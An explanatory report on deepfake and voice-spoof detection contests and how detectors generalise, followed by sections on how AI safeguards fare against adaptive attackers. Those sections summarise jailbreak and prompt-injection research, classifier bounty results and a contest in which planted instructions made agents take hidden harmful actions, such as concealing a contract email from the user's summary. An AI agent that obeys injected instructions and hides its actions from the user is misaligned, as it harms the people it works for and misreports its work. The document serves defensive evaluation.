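The DeepFake Game Competition (DFGC) alternated between making and detecting fakes over six one-week phases (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2021, *DFGC 2021*). In each creation phase, each team submitted 1,000 images in which it had replaced one person's face with another's. The organisers scored the images on quality, resemblance to the right person and how well they fooled the detectors from the previous detection phase. In each detection phase, teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on the fakes from the week before.

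Teams could submit up to ten times a day and watch a live leaderboard. Of all these contests, this one came closest to giving attackers the real detector's output, although they saw only a score averaged across all the rival detectors.

The organisers measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine image. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

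| | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of fakes to detect | 4 | 10 | 21 |
| Detection teams on the leaderboard | 15 | 27 | 28 |
| Detectors submitted | 208 | 361 | 1,050 |
| Best AUROC | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Median AUROC | Above 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The best detector recovered from the new attacks, but the typical one kept getting worse. The top three detection teams had all made extra fakes to imitate the methods they expected, and two had also trained on fakes altered to mislead detectors. The rules limited training to the Celeb-DF video collection and material derived from it, so the defenders had to guess what their opponents were doing. Peng and colleagues conclude that learning about the opponent, by inference or by repeated tries, can help more than designing a more complicated detector.

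The final score of 0.94 is probably somewhat inflated, because there was no hidden test set. Teams could see their scores on the same fakes that decided the ranking, and the winner was the best of 1,050 submissions.

The order of moves also favoured the defenders. In the fifth week, the best creation team scored 2.83 against the previous detectors. When the organisers rescored the fakes against the final detectors, the best score fell to 2.42. They chose this order because fakes usually come before detection, but a forger can wait until a detector is in use. If the contest had stopped a week earlier, the attackers would have looked considerably stronger.

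Two teams finished in the top three on both sides. When they attacked, they had a good idea of how a strong detector works, and when they defended, they could guard against tricks they had used themselves. A company that tests its own detector has similar knowledge of both sides, but a bank usually knows much less about its forgers.

The winning detectors had adapted to these particular opponents without becoming better in general. On test data from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, the best AUROC among the final detectors was 0.68, and detectors' results in the two contests were almost uncorrelated. The two best detectors from Facebook's challenge likewise scored 0.68 and 0.70 on the fakes from the last creation phase, compared with 0.90 and 0.95 on the original Celeb-DF fakes.

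In 2022 the organisers switched from images to video and added a private test set. *DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes three creation rounds, with each team allowed to submit two sets of 80 clips per round. Detection teams could submit twice a day against a public test set that grew after every round. They could train on any public data except the contest's own clips, so again they could not learn directly from their opponents' fakes.

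Five human raters judged the clips, and the leading detectors at the time scored each set from 0 to 10 on how well it passed as genuine. For a rough baseline, the organisers entered a set made with the same face-swapping tool in every round. It scored 2.5, 5.8 and 2.6, and the best competing sets scored 3.2, 7.8 and 5.1. Scores varied between rounds because the detectors and source clips changed, but the best attacker's lead over the baseline grew from 0.6 points to 2.0 and then 2.5. By the last round, the three best detectors on average rated the best fakes about as likely to be genuine as fake.

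In 2021, attackers commonly made small pixel changes to mislead detectors. In 2022, only four sets used this method, and it seemed to help little. The organisers suspect that video compression, which also causes trouble for detectors, wiped out most of the effect.

On the detection side, 25 teams appeared on the leaderboard and eight supplied their code for the final test. The winner's AUROC was 0.95 on the public set and 0.91 on the private one. The three finalists with the highest public scores finished in the last three places. One of them scored 0.45, worse than guessing, on the part of the private set that came from face-swapping apps and YouTube. With a threshold in the middle of its scale, the winner missed 22% of the private fakes and flagged 13% of the genuine clips as fake.

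### Attackers who see the real detector's answers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested attackers with more access than the contests allowed. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists several attacks that need no knowledge of a detector's inner workings. One succeeded more than 80% of the time but needed many queries. Another trained a stand-in to imitate the real detector and succeeded more than 90% of the time against RawNet2 and AASIST, although its success depended on how well fakes that fooled the stand-in also fooled the real detector. *SHIELD* (2025), which proposes a defense, cites earlier work in which altered fakes cut the accuracy of advanced voice detectors to nearly zero.

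*2D-Malafide* (2024) adapted the Malafide filter to images and significantly reduced the performance of recent face deepfake detectors, whether or not the attacker had access to the target detector.

These experiments may overstate the danger to commercial products, because most of them test published detectors and researchers report the attacks that worked. But at least one company has found the same weakness in its own detector. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes how Resemble AI keeps testing the voice detector that its customers use. An automated search applies combinations of everyday audio processing to recordings. Some combinations reliably reversed the detector's verdict while leaving the words intelligible and the speaker recognisable. The company then retrains the detector on what the search finds.

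In this exercise, the defender can train on the attacks that succeeded, a step the face contests left out. The exercise is also easier than defending against a stranger, because the company can query the detector as often as it likes while searching for attacks and learns of every success, whereas a criminal would try to keep a working attack secret.

### What the contests do not measure

None of the two-sided contests shows how an attacker's success grows with the number of tries. In the last two phases of DFGC 2021, the creation teams made about 19 submissions each and the detection teams about 38, but the published results do not compare a team's first attempt with its last. The number of tries matters a great deal in practice, because a telephone bank can lock an account after a few failed calls, but someone spreading a fake clip online can post it again from a new account.

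The feedback attackers received also varied between contests. The ASVspoof 5 volunteers could test their voices on stand-in detectors, the ADD 2023 teams got a complete detector to attack in the second round, and the DFGC teams saw average scores. An attacker who calls a bank learns whether the call got through, but perhaps not why it failed. ADD 2023 gave the same teams more feedback in the second round than in the first, but the target speakers and the competing detectors also changed. A bank therefore cannot tell from the results how much safer it would be if it revealed less.

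The contests did not measure the attackers' effort either. The winning creation team in 2021 trained a separate model for each pair of faces, which may be worthwhile for a prize or a large fraud but not for a small one. The scores were also averages over hundreds of fakes, whereas a forger needs only one that works and can pick the best.

The speed of retraining may matter most over time. Suppose forgers need *a* days to find a new attack after each update of the detector, and the defender then needs *r* days to notice the attack and retrain. If the cycle repeats, the share of the time during which a working attack exists is

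exposed share = r / (a + r)

If, for illustration, forgers take 20 days to beat a detector and the defender takes 30 days to stop the new attack, a working attack exists 60% of the time. If the defender takes only 5 days, that falls to 20%, even if the detector is no better at catching attacks it has never seen. The 2021 contest's rules gave each side one week, so its results don't show how fast either side would have worked without that schedule.

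## What made detectors generalise better, and how far

Fast retraining limits how long a new attack works, while a detector that copes with unfamiliar speech makes one harder to find in the first place. Voice detectors have become much better at this since 2021, mostly because of pre-trained speech models and more varied training recordings. The improvement is smaller than the best published error rates suggest, because many of those come from tests that resemble the training data.

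### Pre-trained speech models

Pre-training needs neither fakes nor labels. In wav2vec 2.0, a pre-training method, the software hides parts of a genuine recording, and the network has to pick the correct sound for each gap from among incorrect ones. To do this well, it must learn what human speech is normally like. Developers then fine-tune the network by continuing its training on a smaller set of labelled genuine and spoofed speech.

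A detector trained from scratch on the 2019 training data has only 2,580 genuine recordings to learn from, so it can easily mistake a quirk of that collection for a sign of real speech. A network already trained on thousands of hours of speech from many speakers and microphones should be less likely to do so.

Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, replaced the first layers of the AASIST detector with XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on speech in 128 languages. They fine-tuned the whole network on the 2019 training data, which contains no telephone or compressed speech, and tested it on the 2021 data. They also tried an extra attention layer, which gives more weight to the most informative parts of a recording, and added noise to the training recordings. The table shows equal error rates (EERs):

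| Version of AASIST | 2021 telephone task | 2021 deepfake task |
|---|---|---|
| Original first layers | 11.47% | 21.06% |
| XLS-R | 6.15% | 7.69% |
| XLS-R and attention layer | 4.48% | 4.57% |
| XLS-R, attention layer and added noise | 0.82% | 2.85% |
| Original first layers, attention layer and added noise | 7.65% | 24.42% |

The winner of the 2021 deepfake task had an EER of 15.64%. Liu and colleagues list three detectors that researchers tested on the same data after the contest. Two used pre-trained models and had EERs of 4.98% and 6.18%, and the third used conventional acoustic features and had an EER of 14.27%. Pre-training therefore seems to explain most of the gain. It probably helped so much on this task because the contest entries had failed mainly by rejecting genuine speakers from unfamiliar sources.

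The 2.85% somewhat overstates the improvement. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with contest entries is unfair, since the rules barred outside speech. It is also the best of three training runs, which averaged 3.69%, and they used the type of noise that earlier work had found best for this test. With the noise that suited the telephone task, the EER was 6.64%. An entrant in 2021 couldn't have known which noise to choose and might have scored anywhere from 2.85% to 6.64%, but even the higher figure is less than half the winner's error.

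In ASVspoof 5, the best EER was 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one. This gap also reflects any other outside data that teams used. The second track, which tested complete verification systems, gives a slightly cleaner comparison because the same team won under both sets of rules. For the open condition, the team kept its speaker verification network and rebuilt its spoof detectors on wav2vec 2.0, and its error score fell from 0.28 to below 0.1.

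### Altering the training recordings

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the recordings, for example with added noise, room echo or compression, and giving each copy the same label as its original. The training data then includes both genuine and fake speech in each condition, so the detector is less likely to rely on the condition itself to tell them apart.

In Tak and colleagues' experiments, augmentation worked much better with a pre-trained model than without one. On the telephone task, added noise cut the EER of the detector that used the pre-trained XLS-R model from 4.48% to 0.82%, but it cut the original detector's EER only from 8.73% to 7.65%. On deepfakes, it made the original detector slightly worse.

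Augmentation protects mainly against the changes that developers think to simulate. The five best entries in the 2021 deepfake task all trained on compressed copies of their recordings, because the organisers had announced that the test would contain compressed speech. That training did not prepare them for the new speakers, who caused most of the errors.

The largest measured gain comes from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*. They trained one network design in five ways and tested it on the 14 public data sets of a leaderboard called Speech DF Arena. The pooled EER in the table uses one threshold for all 14 sets:

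| Training method | Pooled EER, 14 sets | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Many public data sets merged, random sampling | 7.16% | 19.65% |
| Equal samples from each spoofing system and each genuine source | 6.46% | 17.84% |
| The same, with five more collections of genuine speech | 5.44% | 13.63% |
| The same, with RawBoost, a common tool for adding noise and distortion | 5.90% | 17.81% |
| The same, with a wide range of alterations instead | 1.45% | 1.41% |

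The alterations in the last row included noise, echo, small changes of pitch, filtering, lost data packets and nine compression formats. The nine included MP3, AAC, Opus, Speex and the neural codec Encodec, all of which the ASVspoof 5 organisers had also used on their test recordings. Their use in the test was public knowledge by 2026, so part of the fall from 13.63% to 1.41% probably reflects foreknowledge of the test. The wide range of alterations also helped on the first track of the ADD 2022 contest, which used low-quality audio. The EER there was 7.03%, compared with 13.79% with RawBoost.

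Developers can also make extra fakes by passing genuine speech through a vocoder and labelling the result as spoofed. Each fake has the same words, speaker and microphone as its original, so the main difference a detector can learn is the vocoder's traces. Two of the five best closed-condition entries in ASVspoof 5 used vocoders in their augmentation, but the organisers did not measure the effect separately. The method can also cause false alarms, since detectors trained in a similar way on neural codecs tend to flag genuine speech that has only been through a codec.

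### Combining several detectors

The ten leading entries in the main track of ASVspoof 5, five in each condition, each combined two to ten detectors. Most teams averaged the detectors' scores, sometimes giving better detectors more weight. Averaging helps when the detectors make different mistakes, because the other scores then dilute one detector's bad score.

Wang and colleagues do not report how much each team gained by combining detectors. In 2019, combining them seemed to help greatly on synthetic speech but hardly at all on simulated replay, and it worsened the winner's result on real replays.

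Good single networks have since matched combinations of detectors. Lin and colleagues' network had a lower EER on ASVspoof 5 than the six combined detectors that won the open condition, though Lin's team had the advantage of two more years and a published test set. All six detectors also used the same pre-trained model, so they probably shared some weaknesses that averaging could not remove.

### Learning from genuine speech alone

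Detectors can also learn what genuine speech is like and reject whatever does not fit, so that they depend less on the fakes in their training data. The company Reality Defender used a version of this idea in ASVspoof 5, which Zhu, Goel and colleagues (2024) describe in *Learn from Real*. They assume that the way a person speaks is related to the words they use, as when anger changes both, and that synthesisers reproduce this relationship poorly.

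In the first of two training stages, the network sees only genuine speech and turns each recording into two sets of features, one for speaking style and one for verbal content. It learns by minimising

loss = D + λR

where D is the average squared distance between the two sets of features, R is a penalty for redundancy within each set, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without R, the network could bring D to zero by producing the same features for every recording. In the second stage, the developers train an ordinary classifier on genuine and spoofed speech, using these features along with those of a pre-trained model.

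The first stage took less than an hour and used 6,000 recordings. It cut the EER on the contest's progress set from 13.4% to 7.1%, and RawBoost then cut it to 3.6%. On the evaluation data, the submitted detector had an EER of 5.56%.

On uncompressed recordings, its detection cost was below 0.1 for 15 of the 16 unseen attacks. The cost was 0.27 for the other attack, the free voice cloner YourTTS, which was also the hardest for the other open-condition teams to detect. Compression raised the average detection cost across all attacks from 0.07 to as much as 0.26, depending on the format. Learning from clean genuine speech evidently did little to prepare the detector for compressed speech.

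The second stage still needs fakes, so this is not a pure test of learning from genuine speech alone. A detector trained only on genuine speech would have no bias towards known attacks, but it would probably also treat genuine speech from an unfamiliar source as suspicious.

### More data, better data or less data

Merging data sets to diversify training can make a detector worse on some tests. In *A Comparison of SSL-Based Feature Extractors and Back-End Classifiers for Spoofing Detection*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) trained a detector built on XLS-R on ASVspoof 5 alone, then on ASVspoof 5 plus MLAAD, a collection of fakes in 23 languages. Adding MLAAD lowered the EER on In-the-Wild, the clips of politicians and celebrities, from 3.96% to 2.02%, but raised it on ASVspoof 5 from 4.73% to 12.37%.

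All of the harm came from compressed recordings. The EER on uncompressed ASVspoof 5 recordings improved from 0.95% to 0.53%, but it reached 32% for one compression format. Dao and colleagues found that the network had grouped recordings by the data set they came from as well as by whether they were genuine, and that the genuine ASVspoof 5 speech had moved closer to the fakes. This is likely because MLAAD supplies only fakes, so any recording property peculiar to it becomes a sign of a fake. The researchers also used In-the-Wild to choose which version of each network to keep, so the results on that set look better than they would on unseen clips.

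The extra data helped much more with Spanish than with Chinese. With English training data alone, the detector had an EER of 17.90% on Spanish speech and 27.23% on Chinese speech. Adding MLAAD, which includes about eight hours of Spanish fakes and no Chinese, lowered the EER to 2.98% on Spanish but only to 23.54% on Chinese.

Balancing the data sources is safer than simply adding data, and Lin and colleagues found that it gave a modest gain. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* that a balance between genuine sources and speech generators is the key to a general detector. Balancing also has a drawback, because a larger share for one source means a smaller share for another.

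Xiao and Dang (2026), in *VeriSpoof*, trained two versions of the same detector, the second (VeriSpoof-Plus) on 12 more data sets. The second version did better on nine of the Arena's 14 test sets and worse on three, including ASVspoof 5. Half of the first version's training data came from ASVspoof 5. The second version's training was balanced across 211 spoof sources, only eight of them from ASVspoof 5.

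Another option is to train on less data. Wang and colleagues describe pruning methods that keep either the most typical or the most unusual recordings of each class, or that drop unreliable recordings near the boundary between genuine and fake. Detectors trained on the remaining data matched or beat those trained on everything and generalised better to new attacks. But Zhu and colleagues cut their EER on the progress set further, from 3.6% to 2.7%, by focusing training on the recordings that were hardest for the network to classify. Difficult recordings are probably useful for training in some data sets and mislabelled in others.

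### Results on other data sets

The four open-condition entries from ASVspoof 5 that teams also ran on other data did much worse there. Wang and colleagues used samples of 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings from each data set, and the full set of EERs, rounded to one decimal place, shows how the four compare:

| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
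| 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| 2021, deepfake | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

Nineteen of the 20 results on other data are above 10%. The 2022 detector of Tak and colleagues, trained on 2019 data, had an EER of 0.82% on the 2021 telephone task, where these newer detectors had 13% to 26%. But it did not generalise better. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Speech DF Arena* and found EERs of 16.24% on ASVspoof 5 and 46.12% on SONAR, a collection of fakes from recent speech synthesisers. Each detector did well on data related to its own training data.

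The ASVspoof organisers also trained one detector, built on wav2vec 2.0, on every combination of three contests' training data and tested each version on 14 data sets:

| Training data | Pooled EER | Average of the 14 EERs |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25.95% | 20.32% |
| 2019 | 21.84% | 17.04% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 15.20% | 11.74% |
| 2015 and 2019 | 23.15% | 17.10% |
| 2015 and ASVspoof 5 | 12.65% | 11.03% |
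| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 13.85% | 11.52% |
| All three | 14.09% | 11.74% |

Training on ASVspoof 5 plus the 2015 data gave the best results overall. Adding the 2019 data made both figures worse, and the average was then the same as for ASVspoof 5 alone. The 2015 data improved the average only because it cut the EER on SONAR from 25.59% to 15.48%. Gains and losses on the other 13 test sets cancelled out.

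### The leaderboards of 2026

Published results have improved quickly since then. In September 2025, the best freely available detector that Dowerah and colleagues tested had a pooled EER of 15.68% on the Arena's 14 sets. By November 2026, VeriSpoof-Plus had reached 2.14%, and Lin and colleagues' detector, which is not freely available, had reached 1.45%.

Much of this comes from training on data related to the tests. Lin and colleagues say that their training data include the official training portions of some of the test sets, though they point out that the test portions often contain different attacks. Xiao and Dang's results make it possible to estimate how much this matters, because the first version of their detector, VeriSpoof-Base, had no training data from eight of the 14 sets. The table averages their published EERs over those eight sets and the other six. XLSR+SLS, the best freely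 available detector of 2025, had trained only on the 2019 contest data:

| Detector | Six sets related to VeriSpoof-Base's training data | The other eight sets |
|---|---|---|
| XLSR+SLS | 5.5% | 20.1% |
| VeriSpoof-Base | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| VeriSpoof-Plus | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Detectors have become better at generalising. On the eight unfamiliar sets, VeriSpoof-Base made less than a third as many errors as the older detector. But its error rate was still about four times as high as on the familiar sets, and its EER on one of the unfamiliar sets, the first track of ADD 2022, was 14%. VeriSpoof-Plus mostly closed the gap, but its training data included material from the same series as six of the eight sets. On Codecfake, a collection of speech rebuilt by neural codecs, the EER fell from 4.97% to 0.12% once training included Codecfake's own training data.

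Even the 6.3% may be optimistic, since two data sets with different names can contain fakes from the same generator. *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise* (2026), a study of fake images, therefore recommends separating training and test data by generator. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) found that detectors could still recognise genuine videos in new data sets but could not reliably detect fakes, and attributes contradictory claims mostly to contaminated data or overlapping generators.

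A low average EER also hides a threshold problem. Xiao and Dang tested VeriSpoof-Plus with a single threshold on 16 data sets, one of which covered seven languages. It labelled 92.9% of the genuine Russian audiobook recordings as fake, although its EER within each language was below 2%. VeriSpoof-Base mislabelled at most 3.1% of the genuine recordings in any language. The extra training data had shifted the scores of unfamiliar genuine speech, so a company using the detector for Russian would have to reset the threshold with genuine Russian speech.

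### Pre-trained models that may have heard the test speakers

A pre-trained model can gain an unfair advantage if its training data contain the speakers in the test, since it may have learned their real voices or recordings. The ASVspoof 5 organisers therefore barred models trained on overlapping speech. This ruled out XLS-R, whose training data included the multilingual audiobook collection from which the organisers took their genuine speech. Dao and colleagues used XLS-R on ASVspoof 5 outside the contest, where the rule did not apply, so their results are not comparable with the official ones.

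Dao and colleagues also compared four pre-trained models, using the same classifier and training data. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were pre-trained on Libri-Light, a collection that overlaps with ASVspoof 5. Their EERs on ASVspoof 5 were 7.41% and 9.36%, better than those of WavLM and XLS-R. Both did worse than WavLM and XLS-R on In-the-Wild, where HuBERT had an EER of 15.13% and XLS-R 2.02%. Dao and colleagues suspect that the overlap helped on ASVspoof 5, partly because the makers of several of its attacks had also used Libri-Light. This is plausible but unproven, since XLS-R also had overlapping training data and did worst of the four on ASVspoof 5.

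Wang and colleagues note that attackers and defenders will probably use the same public speech in practice, so a test with no overlap between their data is not fully realistic. However, most bank customers have never recorded an audiobook, so overlapping data could make a detector look better than it would be on their voices.

### Entries that share a design

Wang and colleagues worry about how similar the leading open-condition entries were, and the similarity goes beyond the choice of pre-trained model. The teams mostly joined that model to a fairly small classifier, and differed mainly in how they altered the training data and combined their detectors.

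The experiments suggest that the classifier matters less than the pre-trained model. When Dao and colleagues kept XLS-R and changed the classifier, the average EER over five data sets ranged only from 5.75% to 7.16%. When they kept the classifier and changed the pre-trained model, it ranged from 5.75% to 18.18%. Lin and colleagues saw similar differences with their own training method, with a pooled EER of 1.45% for w2v-BERT 2.0, 4.33% for the large version of WavLM and 15.67% for AASIST, which has no pre-training.

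Detectors can therefore still improve without a new design when somebody releases a better pre-trained model. But few organisations can make one, since XLS-R was trained on 436,000 hours of speech. Detectors that different companies build on the same few models may fail on the same recordings, so buying a second detector from another company may add less protection than it seems to.

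## How AI safeguards have fared against adapting attackers

Developers build many AI safeguards as they build the newer voice detectors, by adapting a pre-trained network with labelled examples. Attackers have had far better opportunities to practise on the safeguards, because anyone with an account can send a guarded AI model repeated requests and read its answers, while the voice detectors mostly faced fixed sets of recordings.

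### How developers guard a language model

Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. Many also add classifiers, smaller programs that read what the user types, what the model writes or both, and block the exchange if it looks harmful. A classifier can make the same two errors as a voice detector, stopping a legitimate request or letting a harmful one through. Companies also review usage afterwards and ban accounts that try to misuse the model.

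In a jailbreak, the user words a request in an unusual way to get a forbidden answer. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act for the user) will read, so the user is the victim. The most worrying jailbreaks are universal, meaning one technique works on most forbidden requests in a field. Somebody trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, and with a universal jailbreak they don't have to find a new technique for each one.

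### Twelve published defenses

Researchers often test a proposed defense against a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that nobody has adjusted to the defense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this makes defenses look much safer than they are. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 published defenses with methods that adjusted to each defense's responses. Most of these defenses had been published with attack success rates near zero. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

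| Kind of defense | Defense | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Extra training on sample attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
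| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a fixed set of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The developers of the three defenses in the second group had trained models on sample attacks, hoping the models would learn to resist others. Voice detectors trained on known attacks caught many new ones, but these defenses offered almost no protection once the attacker adapted.

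The four separate detectors are the defenses most like a spoof detector. After each try, the automated attack received the detector's verdict and confidence score, far more feedback than a forger gets from calling a bank. Many of the successful inputs looked like routine office notes, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that a detector could catch them only by blocking a lot more harmless text as well. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either, though the researchers still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

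Keeping MELON's design secret helped, but not enough to rely on. An attacker who knew nothing about the defense succeeded 76% of the time, and one who had read the paper and the code succeeded 95%.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, human contestants succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with one program, so a typical contestant may not have been better than the program. But the results show that a defense can pass an automated test and still have weaknesses that people will find.

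Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defense at all. A 95% success rate therefore shows that a determined attacker can break a defense, but not whether doing so takes an hour or a month.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The strongest public evidence for the defenders comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It built classifiers to block only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Its developers used a "constitution", a statement of which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable, to generate large amounts of artificial training data. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the output as the model writes it. The system required 23% more computing and refused 0.38%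 of ordinary traffic.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found new attacks that worked against this design because each classifier checked only one side of the conversation. They built three successors. The first judges each answer together with the question. The second runs a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange and passes about 10% of exchanges to a better one. In the third, the first check is a probe, a simple formula computed from signals inside the guarded model, which adds almost no compute.

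Anthropic had people attack each system under a bounty programme. Attackers had to get answers to eight forbidden questions with a single technique. Cunningham and colleagues counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Techniques that answered all eight | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
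|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and their one success took 30 hours. The lower cost matters as much as the security result, because a company is more likely to run a cheap safeguard on all its traffic. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in the final version, but an updated version of the old design had already achieved most of that drop, refusing only 0.073% by 2026.

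Attackers found one vulnerability in the final version in 198,000 attempts, which is weak evidence that it is safer than the old design. At the old design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and attackers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is stronger evidence. This comparison is still rough because the guarded models, some of the questions and the bounty terms changed between tests.

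The bounty programme also missed some weaknesses. No participant found a technique that got the third system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Getting past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the old design. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker might therefore get past the safeguard and receive bad advice, but the gap between the two scores suggests that a better jailbreak would do less damage to the answers.

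### Hours of expert effort

Another way to judge a safeguard is to time how long skilled attackers need to break it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. But its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two systems released six months apart. AISI's experts broke the first system's biological safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system's safeguards took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

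The finished jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the newer safeguards protected the model only by making a jailbreak harder to find. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did. It cautions that its tests measured whether the model complied, not whether the answers were accurate or usable by a beginner.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and progress has been uneven. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Some classifiers cover only one category of request and leave the others much easier to attack. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to protect, because a user can cheaply undo the refusal training and switch off any classifier.

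AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defenses. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models, so companies can't count on smarter models being more robust.

Companies have invited this kind of testing. OpenAI says AISI began attacking the company's biological safeguards in May 2025, as a continuing programme rather than a check tied to one launch. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts still found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

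### Public contests for attackers

The closest equivalents of the biometric contests are public red-teaming contests, in which people attack AI models to test them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by Gray Swan AI and sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that 13 models would read while working as agents.

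The contest had 41 scenarios, in which the agents used office and household tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. An attack generally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

About 3% of attack attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results look much worse when counted by scenario. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

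Some scenarios were probably much harder than others. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Uneven effort may also explain part of the gap, since people could choose which scenarios to attack.

Unlike the voice and face contests, this one gives some idea of how success grows with the number of tries. Total successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. For some models the total rose faster for a while, possibly after someone found an effective, reusable strategy. However, these totals combine all the contestants, and the developers did not repair their models between attempts.

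Dziemian and colleagues regard the success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this type, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this. However, the requirement to hide the attack lowered the rates. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but the final answer often failed the concealment test. Contestants also had only one message per attack, so they could not respond to what the agent did.

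### Attacks that carry over between models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5.

Whether an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Practising on a weak model that anyone can download therefore does little to help an attacker beat the strongest one. An attacker who beats the strongest model has probably also found a way into most of the others.

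These transfer rates are probably too high, because contestants could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model and use it on the next. Some successful attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so an attack's first success was partly luck.

Some of the attacks fell into groups that were nearly identical. The largest group had 63 attacks, all written by one contestant, and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One skilled person can therefore matter more than the average success rate suggests.

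Attacks also carried over between models in an earlier contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks found on OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred best, and warns that shared weaknesses could make different AI systems fail together. Voice detectors built on the same few pre-trained models carry a similar risk.

Newer models resist the old attacks better. Sixteen percent of the collected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the 2026 contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% comes from a fixed list of attacks, the kind of test that made the 12 published defenses look safe.

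### What developers reported in 2026

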